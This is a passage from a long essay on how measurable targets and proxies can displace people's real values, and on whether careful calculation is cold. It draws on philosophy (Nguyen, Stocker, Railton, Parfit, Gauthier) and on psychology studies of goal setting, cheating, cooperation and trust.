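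The word "unmodified" matters because nearly everyone first gets their values from other people. Ruth took her idea of good parenting from parents she admires, but adapted it to a particular nine-year-old. The definition applies whether or not the person consents. Many people, for example, buy a step counter because they hope it will change what they want to do.

Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in the magazine US News & World Report. Before the rankings, applicants often chose a school by reading about its mission, visiting and talking to people, which made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. The ranking formula gave most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. A school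 that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually changed to suit the rankings.

Nguyen doesn't count the schools as a clear case of capture, since an administrator could chase the rankings under pressure and keep her own values. He thinks most of the applicants were captured, because they seemed to care about the rankings directly. This is hard to establish from the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read, because applicants who know that employers look at the rankings have good reason to talk about them constantly. A clearer example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the warning and became very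 keen to move up, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it.

Nguyen explains what is wrong with capture using an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value partly by trying out goals and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. So he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy. A captured climber might be just as miserable pursuing difficulty but wouldn't treat the misery as a reason to change goals.

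John and Shelley had a good holiday on the narrow reading of success, since they reached their step counts. On the broad reading, they did badly if they still cared about their friend and the opera. But if capture had gone further and they cared only about steps, even on reflection, we could not fault them on the broad reading. To criticize the change, we would have to say that their earlier values were better, or that the new ones would leave them bored and lonely. Nguyen mostly says the latter, which is a claim about what makes people's lives go well that evidence can support or undermine.

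### Using a proxy without being captured

A person can use a step counter and stay in control of it. Nguyen describes wanting to be fit in a sense that is hard to put into words, which includes feeling good in his body and losing the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. He could aim for a daily step count for a few months, then keep the target, add others or drop it, depending on whether he felt better.

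The opposite case, which Nguyen calls application capture, is easy to miss because the person's stated values never change. An academic says sincerely throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding. But she judges her own articles by how often other people have cited them and how highly ranked the journals were, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well.

Her choices reveal more when the measure and the value conflict. Suppose Daniel asks to have dinner at a friend's house on Thursday, which would bring Ruth's total for the week down to three. The target exists so that Daniel can rely on her and learn to manage without her, and an evening with a friend helps with the second. If she says no to protect her total, she has let the dinners replace the reason for having them.

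### The case for metrics

Nguyen's later book, *The Score*, compares metrics with the scores in games. A player can drop the goal of winning when the game ends, but an employee who drops her performance targets may lose her job. *The Score*, an episode of the podcast *99% Invisible*, retells his account of policing in New York, which he admits he learned from the television drama *The Wire*. Nobody could tell which precincts were doing well, so the city began to count arrests and closed cases. At first this worked very well, because the numbers exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to improve their numbers by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once.

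Nguyen therefore concedes much to defenders of metrics. He thinks metrics are especially useful for coordinating large efforts, such as vaccination campaigns, when everyone counts the same thing in the same way. But people measure deaths in the same way and mental health in different ways, so they tend to give deaths too much attention and mental health too little. The game designer Jane McGonigal goes further than Nguyen and calls turning tasks into games a force for good, because it can make dull tasks fun. Someone who has failed for years to exercise may reasonably prefer a crude target to a subtle value if she would act only on the target.

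A defender of metrics can also say that the alternative is often somebody's unexamined judgment. A law school applicant with no lawyers in the family may have learned more from a public ranking than from a school's mission statement. And if a metric is bad, people can look for a better one. For example, a city could ask a random sample of residents whether they had been victims of crime, and police officers couldn't improve that figure by refusing to record complaints.

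Henderson's *Value capture is monocropping for the soul* describes the three responses that the book considers: build better metrics, abandon metrics along with the large institutions that rely on them, or use metrics only where they are appropriate. Nguyen favours the last, which he calls value federalism. He rejects abandoning large institutions partly because he has chronic health conditions and depends on such institutions. He also expects better metrics to lead to the same kind of capture. He may be right about the capture, but he seems too pessimistic about the harm. A police force obsessed with a survey of victims would still neglect things the survey left out, but it would have less reason to turn victims away.

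### Why the top score overstates the gain

A score can mislead people even when nobody games it and nobody's values change. Suppose Ruth wants a maths tutor for Daniel and compares tutors by their past pupils' exam results. These depend partly on how well a tutor teaches and partly on luck, such as which pupils happened to sign up:

score = value + error

Suppose that value and error are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a tutor scores 3, the value and the error add up to 3, and since they have the same distribution, each is expected to be 1.5. Ruth should therefore expect only half of the tutor's lead over the average tutor to be real.

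More generally, the expected value is the score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from value:

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of the value, a score of 3 would mean an expected value of only 0.75.

Ruth should still hire the top scorer if the scores are all she has, because on these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value. She would be wrong, though, to think she had gained 3 points. Comparing more tutors finds a better one on average, but it also increases the amount by which the top score overstates that tutor's value. If value and error each have a variance of 1, the top scorer of five tutors will on average score about 1.6 and have a value of about 0.8. The top scorer of a hundred will on average score about 3.5 and have a value of about 1.8,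 while the best teacher among the hundred will have a value of about 2.5.

A separate check helps. Suppose Ruth arranges a trial lesson and scores it, and the error in that score is as large as the error in the exam results but independent of it. If the tutor who scored 3 on results also scores 3 on the lesson, the expected value rises from 1.5 to 2. If the tutor scores 0 on the lesson, the expected value falls to 1.

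The advice to hire the top scorer fails when errors are rare but huge. Suppose exam results measure teaching perfectly, except that each tutor has a 1% chance of a typing mistake that adds 10 points. A tutor who scores 3 almost certainly deserves that score, but one who scores 10 is almost certainly an average tutor with a typing mistake. Among a hundred tutors, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%, and a tutor who benefits from one will nearly always come top.

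People can also create errors on purpose. If tutors know that parents compare exam results, some will turn away weak pupils, which raises the tutors' scores without teaching anyone anything. The more parents rely on the results, the more tutors gain by doing this.

### Missed targets and false reports

People can also falsely claim to have reached a target. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether setting a goal makes this more likely. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had managed in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

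Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary, ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words, and put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes. They had good reason to think nobody could compare the two. But each student had received a unique set of letters in one extra round, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

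| | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, with $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Falsely claimed nine words after making eight | 4 of 27 rounds | 10 of 29 rounds | 16 of 33 rounds |

False claims were most common after a near miss. Carelessness probably explains few of them, because a careless student should underclaim as readily as she overclaims. Students told to do their best did roughly that, but students with goals overclaimed more than they underclaimed. The students also weren't simply after money. Those in the paid group could have taken all $14, but only one took any money for a round she admitted missing, and she took $1.

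The students with an unpaid goal are the most interesting, because a false tick gained them only the appearance of having met a target that a stranger had set a few minutes earlier. But the evidence about them is the weakest, because the difference between their 22.7% and the 10.5% in the do-your-best group only just reached statistical significance, and only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The result for the paid group is more secure. Most students in every group reported honestly, and the goals didn't clearly improve performance, perhaps because a minute is too short for extra effort to make much difference.

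Later work mostly supports the main finding. Belle and Cantarelli (2017), in *What Causes Unethical Behavior?*, combined 137 experiments and listed challenging performance goals among the causes. An exception is *Managing in the new normal*, a remote-work experiment in which participants often lied about their work, but no more under one type of goal than another. Still, the kind of goal may matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that goals about learning led to less unethical behaviour than goals about results, with no loss of performance.

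### The dispute over goal setting

In *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), two of the researchers behind the word experiment and two others made a much broader case against targets. They argued that managers should treat goal setting like a prescription drug, with a careful dose and a warning label. One of their examples was Sears, whose car repair staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs after the company set them a sales target of $147 an hour. Another was the Pinto, a car that Ford wanted on sale by 1970, weighing under 2,000 pounds and priced under $2,000. Ford met these targets, but managers had signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it.

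They also cited experiments, including one in which Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained both bad grammar and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given the explicit goal of correcting either the grammar or the content.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose goal-setting theory was the main target, replied angrily in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes when hundreds of studies showed that specific, difficult goals improve performance. They wrote of the word experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They added that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

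In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics agreed that the finding wasn't typical and said that this was their point, since researchers had rarely given anyone in a goal-setting experiment a chance to cheat and so had rarely seen cheating. The critics compared the anecdotes to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx, which didn't prove that the drug was dangerous but were a good reason to investigate.

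The critics have the stronger argument here. An experimenter who counts only solved anagrams can't learn what people neglected in order to solve them. Hundreds of such experiments are strong evidence that goals help people hit targets, which is success on the narrow reading, but weak evidence about everything else. But Locke and Latham were right about the corporate disasters. Plenty of companies set hard targets and sell safe cars, and nobody can tell from Ford's case alone how much the target contributed. The word experiment also doesn't show that goals do more harm than good overall. A goal that helps thousands of people exercise may well be worthwhile even if some of them exaggerate in their exercise diaries.

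### Whether reaching goals makes people happier

Nguyen objected to value capture partly because he thought it makes people's lives worse. Psychologists have studied related questions, though not value capture itself. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (2015) combined 108 samples and found that people who make progress toward their goals tend to report greater well-being. This doesn't show whether success should mean meeting targets or acting on one's values, because a target such as a step count is also a goal.

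It matters whose goal a person is pursuing. When researchers followed participants through a semester, progress toward goals predicted rises in well-being, and participants gained most when their goals suited their own psychological needs. Psychologists call a goal self-concordant if a person pursues it out of interest or conviction rather than from guilt or outside pressure. In the newest meta-analysis, Sezer et al. (2024) found that people with self-concordant goals put in more effort, attained more and reported greater well-being. The correlations among the factors were above 0.40 in one version of their model and at least medium-sized in another, which is large for this kind of research. Some of the causation may run the other way, since happy people probably find it easier to feel that their goals are their own.

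The results for money and status are weaker but in the expected direction. Across 259 samples, Dittmar, Bond and colleagues found in *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* that well-being correlated at −0.19 with broad measures of materialistic values, but at only −0.08 to −0.11 with measures of how much people emphasised money alone. Bradshaw et al. (2022) measured how far extrinsic aspirations, such as wealth, fame and good looks, predominated among a person's goals. This correlated at −0.22 with well-being and 0.23 with ill-being.

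A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in well-being between people, so plenty of people who care mainly about money must be content. The figures also measure what people want, not what happens when they get it, and unhappy or insecure people may turn to money for comfort. Still, Bradshaw et al. found harm most consistently when such goals outweighed a person's other goals, which resembles Nguyen's third condition. Someone who wants a higher salary among many other things has less to worry about than someone who judges her whole life by it.

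People also value things other than well-being. A woman who spends ten years exposing a fraud may be less happy than if she had left it alone, and she may still be right to think she succeeded.

### Deciding in advance when to drop a proxy

Since a captured person may not notice any change in her values, she can't rely on noticing. She can arrange a check before she starts. Ruth might write down four things:

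| | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| The value | Daniel can rely on me and is learning to manage on his own |
| The proxy | Home for dinner four weeknights out of five |
| The review date | The last weekend of the school term |
| What would make me drop the proxy | I kept to four dinners, but he was in serious trouble for weeks and I heard about it from someone else |

The last entry takes the most thought. It has to be about the value, not the proxy, because too few dinners would show only that Ruth had missed her target. The academic who reviews her career by looking up her citations will never find out that citations are a poor guide. Ruth should also write the entry now, because after three months of perfect attendance she will want to believe that the dinners worked.

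Before she starts, she can improve the proxy by asking how she could meet it without doing Daniel any good. Most obviously, she could answer work messages at the table, so she might count only dinners without her phone. The warning label in *Goals Gone Wild* lists similar questions for managers, such as whether a goal is too narrow, whether its time horizon is long enough and how it might tempt people to behave unethically. Ethical Systems' *Goals Gone Wild* (2020), a guide for companies that draws on the article, recommends rewarding leaders for creating supportive workplaces, so that they consider both the numbers and how they meet their goals.

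The fixed date also keeps her from giving up too easily. If Ruth could reconsider the target whenever she liked, she would do it when an interesting meeting tempted her to miss dinner. Unless something goes badly wrong, she should keep to the dinners until the end of term and then judge them.

The finding in her last entry is also a proxy, and if she started questioning Daniel every night so as not to miss any trouble, it could do as much damage as the dinners. But she looks at it only once a term, nobody rewards her for it, and it is unlikely to go wrong in the same way as a count of meals. If she learns in December that Daniel hardly speaks at dinner but tells her everything on the walk to school, she can replace a dinner or two with more walks and choose another date to check again.

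## Deciding how much to calculate, and whether calculation is cold

Ruth has now written down a target for her evenings with her son, Daniel, and a date for checking whether it works. Some parents would find this sensible, and others would find it chilling. Those who are uneasy may think that someone who plans and measures like this doesn't feel much, or that Ruth feels a great deal but is still using Daniel to make herself a good parent. These complaints need separate answers, because how warm or reserved people are doesn't determine whether they use others or care about them for their own sake.

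### The straw Vulcan

The best-known unfeeling reasoner in popular culture is Mr Spock, the science officer in the TV series *Star Trek*. His father comes from the planet Vulcan, whose people suppress their emotions and try to live by logic. The website TV Tropes coined the term "straw Vulcan" for characters whom writers present as rational but who reason so badly that a more passionate colleague has to solve the problem. Julia Galef, who co-hosted a podcast on rationality, borrowed the term for a 2011 talk, transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*.

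In one of Galef's examples, Spock's shuttle crashes among hostile aliens. He shows them his superior weapons and expects them to flee, but they get angry and attack. Spock calls this illogical. Galef replies that he had plenty of evidence that people get angry, so he forecast badly and defeated his own purpose. Straw Vulcans also refuse to act without complete information, distrust every intuition and value only what they can count, such as money or productivity. Galef finds this last habit incoherent. If it makes no sense to be happy that a friend is alive, it makes even less sense to care about efficiency, which is useful only as a means to things like a friend's survival.

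She accepts that emotions often spoil decisions, as when anxious people overestimate risks. But she argues that someone with no feelings about any outcome would have no goals to reason towards. This is close to Hume's view that reason serves the passions. Philosophers who think reason can set ends by itself would reject it, and could point out that people keep promises even when they feel nothing about them. But their view doesn't imply that a rational person has no feelings.

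Like Hume, Galef accepts that a feeling can rest on a false belief, as when a woman is angry with her husband for not asking about a presentation she never told him was important.

### What emotion contributes to a decision

Galef also argues that people need emotion to choose between options, even once they have goals. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to a part of the brain that links thoughts to emotional reactions. They reasoned normally in tests, but their jobs and relationships fell apart. Damasio offered one of them a pen or a cheap wallet. The man took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, then left a message asking to swap it for the pen.

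Damasio's group also tested such patients with a card game. Players drew from four decks, two of which paid more per card but carried occasional losses large enough to wipe out the gains. Healthy players learned to avoid these two decks and began to sweat slightly before drawing from them, apparently when they still couldn't say what was wrong. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept drawing from the bad decks. The researchers concluded that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options before they have worked out why.

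Later experiments weakened this conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards. In the original game the bad decks start with a run of gains, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When the losses came sooner, patients with similar brain damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients in the original game may therefore have done badly because they had trouble changing their minds, not because they lacked an emotional warning.

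Emotion can also cost people money. In a 2005 study by Baba Shiv, Damasio and others, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned either nothing or $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted money should have bet in all twenty rounds. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds and made more money than healthy players, who bet in about 58% because they became cautious after losing. Suppressing emotion may therefore help with a string of small favourable bets, but the patients' broken marriages and lost jobs suggest that it would be a poor general policy.

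### When to stop calculating

A person can have ordinary feelings and still be tiresome because she never stops calculating. But calculating takes time, and an agent who wants good results has to take that time into account. Galef points out that people would pay an extra dollar for a much better sandwich but not $300 for a slightly better one, and she thinks they should treat information the same way.

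Suppose Ruth can't tell which of two swimming clubs would suit Daniel better, and the better club is worth 10 points more. If she guesses, she has a 0.5 chance of picking the better club. An evening of research would raise that chance to 0.8, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. If she values a free evening at more than 3 points, she should guess.

She can't do this sum before every choice, because the sum also takes time. In *The Rational Temper*, the philosopher Brand Blanshard compared the over-careful person to a man who insures himself against so many things that he has no income left to live on. His remedy, which he took partly from John Stuart Mill, was to rely on habits and well-tested rules for most choices and save serious thought for the few that need it. But he admitted that people who see the world clearly and think before they act tend to be sober, and he didn't expect them to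 be as high-spirited as people who do neither.

Galef quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on a man who tries to choose a wife by estimating the probability and utility of every possible consequence of marrying each candidate. After years of research, he finds that the woman he has chosen has married somebody who simply fell in love with her. Galef replies that a man who really wanted to marry well would have allowed for the delay. She is right, but her reply addresses only the delay, and the woman might have disliked his method just as much if he had finished in a week.

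### The visitor and the drowning wife

In *Against Rationalism*, Rosen borrows the novelist Stendhal's comparison between Don Juan, the legendary seducer, and Werther, the lovesick hero of a novel by Goethe. Don Juan has strong feelings, so he isn't cold, but his feelings depend on whether the people he meets help or obstruct his plans. Werther loves one woman, and his love makes the whole world more vivid to him. Stendhal thought Werther was the happier man. Rosen observes that Don Juan may satisfy just as many desires and carry out just as many projects, so these common measures of a good life don't capture what he is missing. Werther is an awkward model because he kills himself, but a person can see what is wrong with Don Juan without envying Werther.

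Don Juan is also selfish, which makes him easy to condemn. The philosopher Michael Stocker described a less obvious case in 1976. You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith comes to visit you again. You tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he is only doing his duty, or what he thinks will do the most good. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He would have gone to someone else if that person had needed cheering up more.

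Stocker criticized moral theories whose reasons for acting would ruin friendships if friends acted on them. The same problem can arise without a moral theory. Suppose Smith visited you because he values having close friendships and knows that they need maintenance. His goal would be good, and he might enjoy the visit, but you would still be a means to that goal.

Bernard Williams made a related point in the same year about a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers wanted to show that he may save her. Williams thought that if the man reasoned that she was his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her just because she was his wife.

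Rosen finds an early version of this concern in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that pity moves people to help before they reflect. Someone who trains herself to decide, each time, whether to act on her feelings may weaken the pity that makes her help. Rosen concludes that people shouldn't be in a position to choose how they respond to suffering. That seems too strong for a surgeon, or for anyone who must choose between a crying child nearby and a silent one in greater danger. But it is a fair warning against treating self-control as good in itself.

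These cases don't count against all reasoning about means. If Smith's goal were to make you in particular less miserable, he could think hard about which day to come and which book to bring, and you would probably be touched. On the broad reading of success, an agent can value a friend for his own sake, so she can calculate on his behalf without using him. Anderson, who thought that actions should express how we care about people, could accept this kind of planning. But the agent's time is limited, so she still has to decide how much of it to give this friend rather than something else, and Stocker's complaint applies again.

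### Railton's two husbands

Peter Railton tried to answer the complaint in a 1984 essay defending consequentialism. He described two husbands. John explains that he looks after his wife because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. She could reasonably be hurt by this. Juan looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. If pressed, he adds that marriages like theirs make the world better, but that isn't why he looks after her.

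Railton called someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan accepts good results as the standard for judging his life, but he doesn't consult that standard before each act. If he came to think he could do more good by living differently, he would try to do so. Railton compared this to a tennis player who plays poorly because he wants so badly to win. The player wins more often when he is absorbed in the game, though he still wants to win and would change his approach if it stopped working.

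Suppose Juan and Linda work in different cities and she sounds low on the phone. He could make an extra trip to see her, or send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a village with no water. The well might do more good. Railton thought Juan might still be right to be the kind of person who makes the trip. Juan might have to love Linda less to be someone who would send the money, and he might then do less good over his lifetime.

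This answers the complaint about motives. When Juan gets on the train, he is thinking about Linda, and if she were drowning, he would jump in without the extra thought. Whether it answers the complaint about using people is less clear, since his love has a condition, and Linda might not like the condition if she heard it.

Railton could reply that most love has conditions. Few people would stay with a spouse who turned out to be a torturer, and few would want a spouse who would stay whatever they did. But Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argued in 1995 that the kind of condition matters. A woman who leaves a cruel friend is responding to something about the friend. If Juan left Linda because his devotion to her did slightly less good than some other life, his reason would have nothing to do with anything she was or did. I think this part of the charge still holds, because although Railton has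 moved the calculation out of Juan's daily life, where it did most of the damage, Linda's place in that life still depends on it.

An agent who isn't a consequentialist of this kind can do better. She may value her husband as one of the things that matter most to her, rather than as a contribution to the general good. She would still leave him at the station if their daughter were ill, but he would probably agree with her. He would have more cause for complaint if she left him there for a slightly better party, but the fault would then be how little she valued him.

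### When pursuing an aim defeats it

The tennis player's problem is general. Mill wrote in his autobiography, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Henry Sidgwick later called this the paradox of hedonism. Hedonists in this sense aim at their own pleasure, but many pleasures come from paying attention to something else. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the game pays less attention to it, and so enjoys it less. A hedonist may therefore get more pleasure if she comes to care about chess for its own sake. Way made the same point about caring about friends.

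Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons*, where he called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them do worse at achieving them. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who cares above all about the quality of her books. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she could do that only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find the work boring. Even if her only aim were to be happy, she might do best to keep caring more about her books than about her happiness.

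Parfit denied that this refutes a theory, though critics often treat it as a refutation. A theory of rationality gives people an aim, and which motives will achieve that aim is a separate question. If people would achieve it better by not thinking about it, someone who accepts the theory should try to stop thinking about it. In an extreme case, she should try to stop believing the theory itself. Parfit called such a theory self-effacing, and it might still be true. If a demon threatened to torture everyone who believed that the Earth is round, we would have an excellent reason to stop believing it, but the belief would still be true.

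This is a good defence of the theory, but it leaves the agent with a problem. If Kate forgot why she adopted her way of living, she couldn't notice when it stopped serving her, but if she kept asking whether it still did, she would be back to monitoring herself. Occasional checks are a compromise: a hedonist could decide each January whether she still enjoys chess and otherwise just play, much as Ruth doesn't reconsider her dinners until the end of term.

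Parfit also judged motives separately from acts. He imagined Clare, who can save either her own child or several strangers from similar harms. She saves her child. A consequentialist could say that her act was wrong because it did less good, but that she acted from a love it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. David Gauthier denied that the two judgments can differ in this way, at least when they are about rationality.

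### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever gets her the most given what the other player does, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects the other player to do the same, even though she could get more by defecting. If everyone could read everyone else's character perfectly, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier made the weaker assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing but not with certainty.

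Whether the constrained maximiser does better depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator, who then exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected scores are:

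constrained maximiser = 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r)

straightforward maximiser = 1 + 4qr

Everyone starts from the 1 point for mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains 2 more when she cooperates successfully and loses 1 when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 more when she exploits somebody. Here are three cases:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | Successful recognition (p) | Exploitation (q) | Constrained maximiser's score | Straightforward maximiser's score |
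|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The constrained maximiser does better only if p ÷ q is greater than 1.5 + 1 ÷ (2r), where p is the chance of successful recognition, q is the chance of exploitation and r is the share of the population like her. Successful recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation when half the population is like her, and more than 6.5 times as likely when only a tenth is. So the disposition benefits people who are good judges of character and live among others who share it, but tends to leave people worse off among strangers who lie well.

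Gauthier also concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to do what it leads to, including cooperating when one could get away with defecting. Many philosophers reject this step. In a case that Parfit adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, it might be rational for a person to become someone who cooperates, yet irrational for her to turn down 5 points for 3 on a given occasion.

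Gauthier later narrowed his claim, proposing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. A constrained maximiser passes this test when her partner cooperates, since she gets 3 points and would otherwise have got 1. Someone whose threat to blow up a shared house has failed doesn't pass, so she needn't carry it out. The narrower claim is much easier to believe, but a critic can still ask why the agent should compare her situation with one that is no longer available, when she could have 5 points now.

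On the broad reading, many people don't face this question, because they value keeping faith with a partner who has trusted them, so their payoffs aren't 5 and 3. Gauthier wanted an argument that would also persuade someone with no such scruples, but he probably didn't find one.

### Cooperating without looking

If others can judge our character only imperfectly, it helps to make it easier to judge. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models how refusing to calculate could do this. Suppose Mia and Jonas have a partnership that gives each of them 1 point a week and has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each week. On average it lasts ten weeks, so it is worth 10 points to each. Every week Mia can betray Jonas, but he would then leave. Usually she would gain 5 points by betraying him, but one week in ten she would gain 30 and he would lose 20. She can find out which kind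 of week it is before deciding.

If Mia looks, she will stay loyal when the gain is 5, because the partnership is worth more, and betray Jonas when it is 30. A week with a partner who looks is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points to Jonas, so he should leave as soon as he sees her look. Since he would leave anyway, Mia would then do best to take whatever gain she found, which is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 points on average. If she never looks, she keeps a partnership worth 10, so she does better not to look, provided that Jonas can tell whether she did.

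*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people cooperate without calculating the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one, participants could find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could observe how they had decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

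The evidence is now much weaker than it looked in 2016. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments, including this one, which was one of two they picked at random. With 1,826 participants, compared with 735 for the original result, they found no significant effect, and the gap between the two results was larger than chance would usually produce. They tested only one result from each paper, so the other findings could still hold. But FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

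Researchers have had similar trouble establishing whether thinking makes people less cooperative. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly. *Registered Replication Report* combined 21 repetitions of one of their experiments. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those who had to hurry gave about 10 percentage points more than the others. But about two thirds of the hurried group had taken longer than the ten seconds allowed, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included everybody. People who decide within ten seconds may already be more generous.

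Rand answered in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* that time pressure is a limited tool and that a meta-analysis with more than 15,000 observations still shows that deliberation undermines cooperation. Isler, Maule and Starmer also found support for his view, using improved tests, in *Is intuition really cooperative*. The question remains open, but Mia's reasons for not looking don't depend on it, because she could be thoroughly calculating by temperament and still decide, once, not to look.

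Signals of this kind can also become wasteful. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, a 2026 modelling paper, examines when people judge others by rigid rules instead of accepting excuses. In the model, people contribute to a shared project to show that they can be trusted later. Whether the practice survives doesn't depend on how much good the project does, so it can survive even if the project does none, as with some displays of loyalty. Earning trust therefore doesn't show that uncalculating behaviour is worth having.

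### Whom people trust

If observers value reluctance to calculate, they should be wary of people who weigh lives against one another. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked participants about people who had answered moral dilemmas differently, such as whether to kill one man by pushing him in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Across five studies, participants preferred those who refused to kill, thought them more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in economic games. The one replication listed by FORRT, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, clearly confirmed the main finding.

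In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a discussion published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether people like those who follow moral rules or those who are trustworthy, since these aren't the same. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, answered that we infer what other people value from their decisions because we can't see it directly. Someone who would kill one person to save five might, in some circumstances, sacrifice you. David Pizarro, her co-author, said in a statement on Newswise that people admire rule-followers because the rules emphasise respect for what other people want, rather than for being sticklers.

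People can weigh consequences in an extreme way, by pushing somebody in front of a trolley to save others, or by giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of friends and family. A follow-up by Everett and others, *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), examined the two separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. People who would harm one to save many were again less trusted throughout. The preference against people who treat everyone's welfare equally was weaker and depended on the role. Participants didn't want them as a friend or a spouse, but had no such objection to them as a political leader. This fits Stocker's example, where Smith's impartiality hurts because he came as a friend. The same impartiality would be unremarkable in a hospital manager, who has to share out beds.

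But not everyone trusts rule-followers more. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) varied features of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm was fatal, and also recorded participants' own moral views. The features of the dilemma affected trust somewhat, but participants' own views affected it much more. Participants trusted people who shared their view on whether to sacrifice one person to save many. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to most people not wanting to push the man.

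These studies show that people distrust those who might sacrifice them for some other gain, which is the complaint about using people. None of the studies asked participants about someone calculating how best to help a particular person, so they don't show whether people also distrust a friend who thinks carefully about which book to bring to the hospital.

### What people mean by "rational"

Part of the suspicion may be about the word "rational". In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) studied how people use "rational" and "reasonable". They collected participants' descriptions of rational and reasonable people and analysed the two words in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and books. They also ran experiments with North Americans and with Pakistani bankers and street merchants, using economic games including the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator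 game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say.

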